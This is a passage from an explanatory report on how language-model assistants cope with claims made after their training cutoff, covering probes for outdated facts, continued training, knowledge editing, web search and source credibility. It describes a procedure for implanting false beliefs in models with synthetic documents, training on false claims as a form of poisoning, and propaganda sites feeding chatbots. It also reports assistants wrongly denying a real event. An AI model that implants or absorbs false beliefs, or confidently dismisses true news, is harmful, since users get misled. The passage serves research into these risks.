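A chronological split offers less protection when the classifier is built on a large language model, because the model's training data may already include how the stories in the test set turned out. Lu and Setiawan checked for this with 2,554 claims, mostly from before the models' cutoffs. They asked Qwen3-14B to judge each claim without evidence, then again with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders.

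The model recognized 42% of the true claims when they included names, but only 13% when placeholders replaced the names. For example, it was certain that Russia had developed a Covid-19 vaccine, but rejected the claim when placeholders replaced the country and the disease. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%, because most of the claims were false and the model now called nearly everything false. Measuring only accuracy would therefore have missed the drop in recognized true claims.

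Hiding the names also removes information a model would need to judge a claim without recalling the outcome, so the researchers ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in 2017. It recognized more true claims with the names hidden. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2-XL is a far weaker model, but the result supports the view that Qwen recalled outcomes instead of inferring them.

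Evidence published after a claim can also reveal whether the claim was true. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen the documents that came with each claim, first only those they could date to before the claim and then all of them. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 84.4%, partly because some claims had no evidence in the first test. Among claims that had earlier evidence, the later documents added 3.1 points, which Lu and Setiawan treat as an upper limit on the benefit of hindsight. A second dataset showed almost no effect because it contained few documents from after the claims.

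These results mean that a good score on old claims, even when the claims are tested in date order, can overstate how well a language model would judge a post-cutoff claim on the day it appears.

### A probe for outdated facts

Classifiers and alarms deal with claims in bulk. To answer a single question, such as who governs Pennsylvania, an assistant needs to know whether that fact may have changed since its cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether a model's internal numbers contain a sign that a fact may have changed, even when the model confidently gives the old answer.

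The researchers wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations, and owners. Each question named a year between 2010 and 2026, and the dates when each person or company held the position came from Wikidata, a public database. They put the questions to six open models with two to nine billion parameters and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

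As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers recorded the hidden state, h, at the start of the model's answer and trained a linear probe on it. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

probability that the fact has changed = σ(w · h + b).

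Here w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe doesn't alter the model or its answer.

The probe's AUROC on facts it hadn't seen in training was 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model. AUROC is the same as the AUC defined earlier, and here it means the chance that a changed fact scores higher than an unchanged one. Methods based on the model's confidence, consistency or apparent correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.56, close to guessing.

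A model's confidence is not a reliable way to detect outdated answers, because the model can be as sure of them as of current ones. Flagging the answers with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, missed 55% of the cases in which the model named someone who had left office before its cutoff. In 31% of those cases, the model was more certain than it typically was of a correct answer. The probe's weights were almost perpendicular to those of similar probes for uncertainty and correctness, so it seems to detect something other than uncertainty.

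### Ruling out the year shortcut

A probe could score well on these questions by using the year instead of detecting anything about the model's knowledge, because a question about 2025 is more likely to involve a changed fact than one about 2012. When Elbadry and colleagues included all years, the AUROC was higher, at 0.94 to 0.98. Their main result is the lower figures, which they got by training and testing only on years after each model's cutoff. They also kept all questions about the same fact together, in either the training or the test data, so the probe couldn't memorize which facts had changed.

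They also asked two models with different training cutoffs identical questions about positions whose holders had changed between those cutoffs, so only the earlier model's knowledge was out of date. The earlier model's probe gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of the comparisons, even when the cutoffs were only three months apart.

That result doesn't fully exclude a subtler shortcut. More time had passed since the earlier model's cutoff, and a probe that had learned only to respond to elapsed time would also pass. Two other tests make this less likely. Removing words about time from the questions lowered the average AUROC only from 0.919 to 0.881. The researchers also built a baseline that uses elapsed time openly, along with how often the position changed hands before the cutoff:

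score = 1 − exp(−ρ × years since the cutoff),

where ρ is the number of earlier changes per year. A football club that changed its coach five times in the ten years before the cutoff has a ρ of 0.5. Two years after the cutoff, its score is 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63.

This baseline needs no access to the model and did better than every confidence-based method, with an AUROC of 0.709 on facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff. The probe scored 0.905 on the same questions. For facts with no earlier change, the baseline can't rank them and scored 0.5, while the probe scored 0.777.

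It remains unclear what the probe detects. A model can't have learned about an event that its training data doesn't mention, but the data may contain hints that a fact will change, such as the date a term ends or reports that a coach is about to leave, and the probe may be detecting these. Consistent with this, the probe did best on facts that often appear near dates in a large public collection of web text (0.945) and worst on facts that rarely do (0.782).

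### What the probe can save, and what it can't tell

An assistant could use such a score to decide which answers to check. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could look up only 20% of the questions and compared ways of choosing them.

| How the system chooses what to check | Share of outdated facts found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Probe for correctness | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the first word | 45% |
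| How often the fact changed before | 49% |
| Probe for outdated facts | 63% |

The simulation supplied the correct answer for every question it checked, so a real system would gain less. More than a third of the outdated facts still went unchecked. Developers who use a closed model can't read its hidden states, so their best option in the table is the history of past changes, which finds about half of the outdated facts and needs only a public database.

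The probe generalizes fairly well to other positions. In a larger set with 18 kinds of fact, training on 17 and testing on the remaining one gave an average AUROC of 0.821. The probe also tolerates an uncertain cutoff. When the researchers treated each cutoff as known only to within a year in either direction, the average on that set fell from 0.882 to 0.840. But all 18 kinds involve one recorded holder or title replacing another. The researchers haven't tested the probe on models larger than nine billion parameters or on other changing knowledge, such as laws and medical guidelines.

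Most rumors don't fit this pattern. The claim "Hartley's has recalled its baby formula" isn't about a new person taking over a position, and the model has no old answer that could have gone out of date. No evidence suggests that the probe would distinguish a real recall from an invented one.

The probe could help prevent false denials about people in office. If a user mentions Governor Shapiro and the model learned in training that Wolf is governor, a high score would give the assistant a reason to check before correcting the user. But the score would be misleading as evidence for a rumor. Suppose a user asks why a football club sacked its coach yesterday. If the club changes coaches often, the probe may well give a high score, and the score will be the same whether or not the sacking happened.

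## Updating the model's weights

A probe can flag an answer as probably out of date, but it can't supply the current one. To put the current answer into the weights, developers can continue training the model on recent text, edit the few weights tied to a particular fact, or train the model on documents written to teach that fact. Continued training on web text also exposes the model to rumors, while the other two methods require someone to establish the truth first.

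### Continued training on recent text

Continued training starts from the model's existing weights and runs on newer text, which takes less compute than starting again from random weights. Its main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which the changes that fit the new text erase older knowledge.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, measured how much computing updating saves and how much the model forgets, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with three billion weights on the first month, then updated it on each of the 113 later months in turn. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with cutoff dates roughly two years apart, each on all the months up to its cutoff. The seven models together processed 1.16 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) and the updated model processed 440 billion, so retraining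 took 2.6 times as much computing.

The usual defense against forgetting is replay, which means mixing old text into each update. If the update in month t uses B tokens and a share α of them comes from the new month, each earlier month supplies (1 − α)B / (t − 1) tokens. With α = 1/2, half of the text in the month 101 update is new, and each of the 100 earlier months supplies 0.5%.

The table shows how much worse each approach predicted web text than a single model trained on all the months together. A value of zero means the two were equally good, and 0.08 corresponds to about 8% higher perplexity, a measure that rises as a model gives less probability to the actual text.

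| Approach | Earlier months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half new text, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| The same, with smaller changes each month | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

When training included replay and made progressively smaller changes to the weights, the updated model remembered old text about as well as the retrained models did. It also predicted current text better, because a retrained model could be up to two years old.

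However, a model trained on last month's web pages may not learn last month's facts. Li and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted names in dated versions of Wikipedia articles. The models often did best on a given month's versions years after training on that month's web pages, possibly because the crawls picked up the Wikipedia changes late. Replay can also hurt performance on subjects that change quickly. It made models worse at predicting the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than the library.

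Newer replay methods need fewer resources. *When to Review* (2026) schedules old examples the way flashcard software does, so the ones the model predicts badly return sooner. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that text the model generates can replace the original training data, which helps developers who no longer have that data.

### Continued training compared with retrieval

In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared ways of giving models facts from after their cutoffs. They collected Wikipedia descriptions of events in 2024 and had two AI models write over 10,000 multiple-choice questions that each required combining several facts. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

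| Model | No update | Continued training | Retrieval | Training on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to follow instructions | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Continued training on the event descriptions added only four to seven percentage points, while retrieval more than doubled the scores. This probably understates what continued training can do, because Yang and colleagues used small, old models and trained only a small set of added weights.

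Training on questions with their answers produced the highest scores, but the training and test questions came from the same event descriptions. The method also gave the model a new component for choosing among options, so part of the gain may come from practice with the multiple-choice format. To use this method on a new rumor, someone would first have to write the questions and correct answers, which is the hard part of the work.

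*From Style to Facts* (2025) found that models retain new numerical facts much less well than new categorical ones, which is discouraging for updating figures such as safety thresholds. It also cites evidence that training a model on new facts can make it more likely to invent others.

### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly, without an ordinary training run. Suppose a developer wants a model that names Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania to name Shapiro instead. When the model processes the words "the governor of Pennsylvania", one of its layers produces a list of numbers, k, which acts as a key. A matrix of weights, W, turns this key into a value, Wk, that steers the model toward "Wolf". The editor computes a change to the matrix, Δ, such that

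(W + Δ)k = v,

where v is a value that steers the model toward "Shapiro". AlphaEdit, a leading method, also restricts Δ so that it barely affects the values for a large sample of other facts.

Editing is quick and takes little compute once someone has written the edit. But each edit needs a subject, an old answer and a new answer, and few rumors fit that form. A model that has never read about Hartley's baby formula has no old answer to replace. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had to break longer stories into many one-sentence edits, and struggled to make each one short enough to work while keeping enough context. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", for example, doesn't identify the amendment. Edited models often learned one part of a story but not the rest, and writing more versions of each edit didn't reliably help.

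### Training on synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues got much better results by training models on synthetic documents, which another model writes to teach a fact. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, with background and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, think of ideas for each type, write the documents and revise them.
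3. Put a fixed tag at the start of each document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model to predict the text of the documents but not the tag.

The researchers normally used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Writing them cost about $80 per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with a cheaper model, not counting training. Models typically began to learn a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A run of this size could plausibly finish within a day, but a developer would still have to test the changed model before releasing it.

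The main side effect is that the model brings the fact up where it doesn't belong. One model, trained on a false account of the drug Relyvrio's approval, mentioned the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. The tag and the web pages reduced this problem considerably but didn't eliminate it. With them, the model still absorbs the content but learns to raise the subject after the tag, which users never type.

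Most of the experiments implanted a single fact in each model, and the largest implanted 40 facts in a small model. An assistant would need updates on hundreds of claims at once.

### How firmly an implanted fact holds

A model can repeat a new fact without using it anywhere else. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 facts in Llama 3.3 70B and measured what they called depth of belief, which is how closely the model treats a statement like something it learned in ordinary training. They used false facts because the model couldn't already have known them. Some were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, while others were plausible technical errors or invented recent events.

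The tests covered three areas:

- Use in related tasks. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, does the model write that temperature into code for a smart oven? Does the change affect its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget?
- Survival under challenge. Does the model keep to the fact when told that its training included something false, when asked to find errors in a text that contains the fact, or when a second model argues against it for four turns?
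- Internal representation. Does a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones in the model's hidden states classify the implanted fact as true?

AlphaEdit did badly throughout. A persuasive prompt worked well in related tasks but often failed when the model was challenged, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found a similar weakness even after training models to rely on facts in their prompts. Synthetic documents passed most of the tests, except with the absurd facts. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it an error when asked to criticize a text. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a second model, Qwen3-32B, at most 10% of the reasoning traces switched between the false version and the true one.

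Models have learned nothing that contradicts false claims about events after their cutoff, and these claims were the easiest to implant. A stricter probe, designed to find any consistent difference between implanted false claims and true statements, detected most of the false claims but none of those about post-cutoff events.

Many of these post-cutoff falsehoods were denials of real events. One was that Indonesia had withdrawn its BRICS application in January 2025, the month it actually joined. Even before training on the false documents, Llama often favored the false version when it answered, because the real events had been surprising. It declined to answer about half of the open questions on these events, citing its cutoff. After the training, it declined only 20%.

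Like a published fact-check, an implanted fact can stop being true, and a firmly implanted one is harder to correct. The models in the study disputed correct objections, citing details from their synthetic documents. A model trained to believe that Hartley's had recalled no baby formula might likewise argue with a parent who has seen a later recall notice.

### When the label doesn't stick

Rumors are harder to train on than ordinary news. To teach a model that a claim is false, developers have to include the claim in its training text, and the model may learn the claim without learning that it is false.

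Slocum and colleagues tested this by starting every synthetic document with a notice that the document was meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. The model easily recognized the warning when the researchers showed it a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, but it didn't apply the warning while learning from the documents.

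One likely reason is that training rewards a model for predicting every token, and a short notice is only a few percent of a document that then asserts the claim at length. The researchers also found that it made little difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Consistency between documents and direct repetition of the claim mattered much more, and a wider variety of documents helped the model apply the fact in new settings. Rumors that spread widely have both repetition and variety, because people reword them as they pass them on.

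Models can learn to reject a claim if they are trained to write the rejection. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) paired 1,611 fact-checked false claims with corrections and trained models to answer each claim with its correction. After training, four small models rejected an average of 76.0% of other false claims, up from 45.8%. The researchers didn't report how often the models rejected true claims, so some of the gain could come from the models doubting all claims more, but training on false claims evidently didn't just teach the models to endorse them.

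Training a model to only pretend that claims were true also kept it from adopting them. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations with a prompt that labeled a set of claims as false and instructed the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer endorsed the claims.

The documents in the two warning experiments asserted a claim throughout, whereas a real fact-check argues against the claim throughout. Models may therefore learn that a claim is false more often from fact-checks than they did from these documents. The results still give developers good reason not to assume that tagging a scraped rumor as misinformation makes it safe to train on.

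### Right answers and wrong decisions

A model may also state a fact correctly and then act as if it were false. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using a game called Guess the Capital. They continued training eight models on text containing false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country. They trained matched models on the same text with the true capitals.

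Each round of the game used eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The trained model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital was one of four listed cities. A fixed rule then picked the card that best fitted the answers. Any two cards differed on four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer could not change the result.

When the researchers compared the two capitals directly, the models trained on the false claim gave the false capital the higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of cases. But in the game, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with truthful training. The rule's tolerance for errors explains only part of this gap. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favored the false side only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful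 training. The game's questions also took a form that never appeared in training, so the models may have learned the sentence about Berlin without learning much that follows from it.

False training did more damage than the false picks alone show. Accuracy in the game was 3.3 to 26.4 points lower than with truthful training, because a mix of answers that fitted both capitals could lead the rule to pick a third city. False training could also change the picks when the model still answered the direct question correctly. With 500 statements per country, the smallest model favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which the pick changed from the correct capital to the false one.

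Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the models. After further training on unrelated text, the number of prompts that drew the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true facts fixed the direct answers, with the true capital ahead in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

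The repaired models' yes-or-no answers had become almost random, so they had lost the ability to answer this kind of question. They did not seem to still favor Berlin, since the rule picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 rounds. The collapse depended on false statements replacing the true ones in the training text. When the two appeared side by side, as they usually would on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The repair results come from three runs of one small model, and in two other model families the corrective training hurt even models that had never learned a falsehood.

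Some of the damage comes from narrow training itself, whether the content is true or false. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, one model lost 4.39 points after training on false capitals, only 0.31 points more than after training on true ones. In a similar experiment with a medical fact, the loss was about 8 points after false training and nearly as large after truthful training.

### A rumor that outlasts its number

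Tian and Rizoiu also used a real rumor from the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020, when Facebook users claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. According to a police update of January 6, 2020, 183 people had faced legal action over fires of all kinds, and police had charged 24 of them with lighting fires on purpose.

The researchers trained a model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text, and then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers claimed that police had made arrests for arson, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after the neutral text. Most of the 15 came from prompts that didn't mention arson. Only seven of the 15 put the number of arrests at 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13. Searching the answers for "183" would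 have missed more than half of the false ones.

To find out which part of the posts taught the claim, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the wrong number, 183, but described charges led to no false claims of arrests, although 41.7% of the answers repeated the number. Correcting only the figure in a rumor like this would leave its main false claim in place.

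Models trained on the false posts kept making wrong decisions even after they had almost stopped giving the false figure of 183. The researchers asked how many people police had charged and checked whether each reply exceeded 50 or 100. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. Later in training, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to three, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 because the models gave other large numbers instead. Neutral training also led to 68 wrong decisions, so the false posts don't explain all of them. Training on the corrected posts reduced wrong decisions to 48, although no model in any group ended up reporting 24.

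The corrected posts are the most encouraging result for developers, since they largely kept the model from adopting the false story and improved its decisions. They are also closer than a rumor with a warning on top to what a developer would want to write after a fact-check. But the study covers only one rumor and a small number of training runs.

### New cutoffs and the life of a rumor

All of these methods take effect only when users get the changed model. The cutoff dates for Anthropic's models come from several of its pages, including *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, an earlier list, and the model overview from October 2026. For Claude Opus 5, the date comes from a news article, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

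| Reported cutoff | Claude models |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 |
| August 2025 | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| January 2026 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 |
| May 2026 | Opus 5 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |

The cutoff advanced four times in 11 months, by one to five months each time. The cutoffs of OpenAI's recent models have advanced at a similar pace. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of models that search the web, reports a cutoff of February 16, 2026, citing the company, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30. A new release doesn't always have a later cutoff. Anthropic lists the same June cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, as for Fable 5.1.

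Users also have to wait between a model's training cutoff and its release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's training data ended in January 2026 and the company released the model on June 9, at least 129 days later. Kauk and colleagues found that the median fact-checked story on Twitter lasted 145 days. A rumor of that length that began on January 31 would have been nearly over when Fable 5 reached users, and the training data would have contained only its first hours. Only a later model's training data could have covered a rumor that began the next day. The next model in the Fable line, Fable 5.1, was released in September, seven months after that rumor began.

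Users of cheaper models have sometimes waited longer for a later training cutoff. Haiku 4.5, for example, was still Anthropic's cheapest current model in September 2026. Its replacement has the same June 2026 cutoff as the more expensive models, so the cutoff no longer depends on price among these models.

More frequent updates would shorten the wait, and the results from *TiC-LM* suggest monthly training is affordable. But even a monthly update would arrive too late for most people who encounter a rumor, since within six hours the average false article has reached most of the people likely to believe it. Updates can help more with rumors that come back, because a model that learned after the first peak whether the rumor was true could answer correctly during a later one.

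## Searching for evidence at answer time

Unlike an updated model, a web search can find a page published minutes ago. But an assistant can make mistakes when it decides whether to search, writes a query, chooses among the results, weighs any that conflict, and writes an answer.

### Deciding whether to search

Early on Saturday, January 3, 2026, the United States struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump announced the capture on social media hours later, and outlets including Fortune (2026) reported it the same day. When Wired asked several assistants about the raid, also within hours, ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, also denied it and added that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude balked at first but then searched the web. According to Marcus's *Why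 ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, neither Claude nor Google's assistant got the news wrong.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). On January 5, its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was how ChatGPT decides when to search, not the training cutoff. It called the failure a product defect because the companies advertise live search.

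The Tow Center's comparison isn't perfect, because there was more coverage to find by January 5 and OpenAI could have changed its search settings. Claude's answer is better evidence for the same conclusion, since its training data had also ended months before the raid, yet it found the news the same day. The training cutoff left the wrong answer in ChatGPT's weights, and that answer reached the user because ChatGPT didn't search.

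Searching takes time and computing, so most platforms don't do it for every question. Software decides from the wording and context of the question, and CJR notes that companies don't disclose how. In principle, an assistant should search whenever

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the answer from the weights is wrong and a search would fix it, L is the harm the wrong answer would do, and c is the cost of searching. If a wrong answer does 50 times as much harm as a search costs, then a search is worthwhile whenever p is above 2%.

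Estimating p is the hard part. A surprising claim about recent news is a reason to search, because the weights can't distinguish a real event after the cutoff from an invented one. But the capture of a sitting president looks like a false premise to a model whose training data ends in 2024, and a system might skip the search for that reason. Perplexity's system may have made this mistake. A company spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question about the capture as "likely fraud". The Tow Center took this to mean that the system used less computing power on the question and so may have answered from old data.

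For questions about who holds an office, the probe for outdated facts could help estimate p. A simpler rule would be to search whenever a question is about an event that could have happened after the cutoff.

Searching more also exposes an assistant to more rumors. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that web search improved some chatbots' answers but made them more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). An assistant that always searches may therefore deny fewer true claims but accept more false ones, depending on how well it handles the remaining steps.

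### Writing the query

The easiest query to write is the user's own question, but a query that repeats a rumor's wording tends to find pages that repeat the rumor. Word-based search methods such as BM25, which favor rare words, show why. A simple version gives each word the weight

log₁₀(number of pages in the index / number of pages containing the word)

and scores a page by adding the weights of the query words it contains.

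Suppose a post claims that Hartley's, the invented supermarket chain, has recalled its baby formula over glass shards. In an index of a million pages, "formula", "recall", "agency" and "list" each appear on 10,000 pages and have a weight of 2. "Hartley's" appears on 1,000 pages and has a weight of 3, while "shards" appears on 100 and has a weight of 4. The official list of recalls doesn't mention Hartley's, because the chain has recalled nothing.

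| Query | Score of the rumor post | Score of the official recall list |
|---|---|---|
| Hartley's formula recall shards | 3 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 11 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| formula recall agency list | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 |

The first query ranks the rumor far ahead, mainly because of the words "Hartley's" and "shards". The second query finds the page that can settle the question. Real search engines also use a site's reputation and the meaning of the text, so the effect is weaker in practice. The first query is still worth running, because a fact-check of the rumor would contain the same rare words. An assistant could run both, using the first to find what people have written about the claim and the second to look where the evidence would be if the claim were true.

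Loaded questions seem to bring back worse sources. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. For each of five topics, he wrote a neutral question, a biased one that assumed a pro-Russian view, and a "malicious" demand for material supporting such a view. On refugees, for instance, the neutral question was how European states support them, and the malicious one was a request for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. The assistants cited outlets linked to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% to biased ones and 24% to malicious ones.

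The slanted questions differed in subject as well as wording, so the wording may not explain the whole increase. An answer can also cite a state outlet to describe or rebut its position.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, held the claims fixed and found a much smaller effect. They put 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked to four assistants, wording each claim six ways, three as a user checking it and three as a user who believed it. Sources rated low in credibility made up 1.8% of GPT-4o's sources when the user was checking the claim and 2.7% when the user believed it, a difference that could be due to chance. Perplexity's share was slightly lower when the user believed the claim.

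All of these claims already had a published fact-check, and the assistants often found it. The user's wording may matter more for a new rumor, because a search for its exact words may find little except the rumor.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

A data void is a search topic with few reliable pages, so unreliable ones dominate the results. Nearly every new rumor starts in one, because the people spreading it publish before anyone has checked it. The void may close within a day if the rumor concerns a major world event, as the *LiveFact* results suggest. It can last much longer if the claim is too obscure for reporters to cover, or if the only reliable coverage is in another language. Someone can also create a void on purpose by inventing a name or detail that appears nowhere else.

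Even where credible coverage is sparse, a single fact-check may help. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a study of such cases by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others. Models rejected 93% of the false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers tend to choose more prominent stories, which may explain some of the gap.

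Researchers disagree about whether propagandists already exploit AI systems on a large scale. The dispute concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's view that the network, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, aims to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic called LLM grooming. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

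Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue that data voids explain the results better. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from two countries, with four repetitions in each, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The citations depended heavily on the kind of question:

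| Questions | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 general | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 specific | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories developing weapons in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues found that the network's sites appeared only in answers on topics that mainstream outlets had written little about. If the network had influenced the assistants broadly, they reason, its sites should have appeared in answers to general questions too. They also point out that the network mass-translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whereas a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on neglected topics.

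This evidence shows where Pravda pages surface, but not why the network publishes them, because a network that translates everything will fill many voids whether or not its operators intend it to. The researchers also wrote the specific questions to match stories found only on Pravda sites, so searches were likely to find those sites. With only 13 questions, one or two unusual ones could change the percentages substantially.

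Two other tests fit the data-void account. Maristany de las Casas asked mostly about widely covered subjects, such as peace talks and refugees, and found only two Pravda links in 300 answers. Vykopal and colleagues asked about specific claims from Russian disinformation campaigns and found about 130 citations of disinformation sites, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as Pravda. A user who asks about a rumor that came from the Pravda network may well see a link to it, though an ordinary user asking about the war probably never will.

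Whatever the network's motives, an assistant that finds a claim only on sites that repeat it should tell the user that it found no reliable source. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, four used it to support a false claim. Of the other 30, only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented its stories as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes a fabrication look like an open question.

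### Choosing sources

Vykopal and colleagues also rated the sources behind each answer, using an existing database of ratings for about 8,000 websites and adding categories such as government sites and research. The percentages of credible and low-credibility sources leave out unrated sites, and they don't add up to 100 because some sites had mixed ratings.

| Assistant | Sources per answer | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Answers citing a disinformation site |
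|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

Only about 2% of GPT-5's rated sources had low credibility, but each answer cited so many pages that 15% of answers cited at least one disinformation site. Perplexity cited far fewer pages and was more selective. An assistant that can support its answer with three good sources gains little from adding 17 more. These results are only weak evidence about the quality of the answers, however, because an assistant can cite a disinformation site to expose it.

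When GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering, 85.8% of its sources were credible and 0.4% had low credibility, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% when it didn't. The averages imply that it reasoned at length for only about a tenth of its answers. If the system decided when to do this, it may have done so for questions that had better sources anyway.

Another approach is to choose the sources before anyone asks a question. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave models claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale and asked them to reproduce the ratings. Without search, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, where 1 is perfect. Built-in web search improved scores only moderately, even though the fact-checks were online.

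The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim. With nine summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90. Across all the models, macro F1 rose by an average of 233%.

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying its last line. Every claim in the test also had a matching article in the database, but few new rumors would have one. The study therefore shows the value of matching claims to existing fact-checks more than the value of reasoning from evidence. It also shows how often models with ordinary web search failed to make good use of a published answer.

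A curated collection avoids propaganda but leaves out most of the current day's news. An assistant could search the collection first, go to the open web only when it finds no match, and apply stricter standards to sources there.

### Weighing sources that conflict

When sources disagree, an assistant shouldn't simply count them. Ten pages that copy one report add almost nothing to the first, whereas two reporters who checked the story separately provide real confirmation. Bayes' rule makes the difference precise:

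odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Three independent reports raise the odds to 27 to 4, or 87%. If two of the three copy the first, the odds rise only to 3 to 4, or 43%. An assistant that counts copies as separate evidence will be far too confident, and a network that publishes millions of translated articles produces many such copies.

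Copies are hard to trace because their origin is often hidden. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian state outlet RT in answers to Spanish, Italian and German questions about Ukrainian war crimes. The link led to an Azerbaijani website that had reposted the article, so a filter that blocked only RT's site would have missed it.

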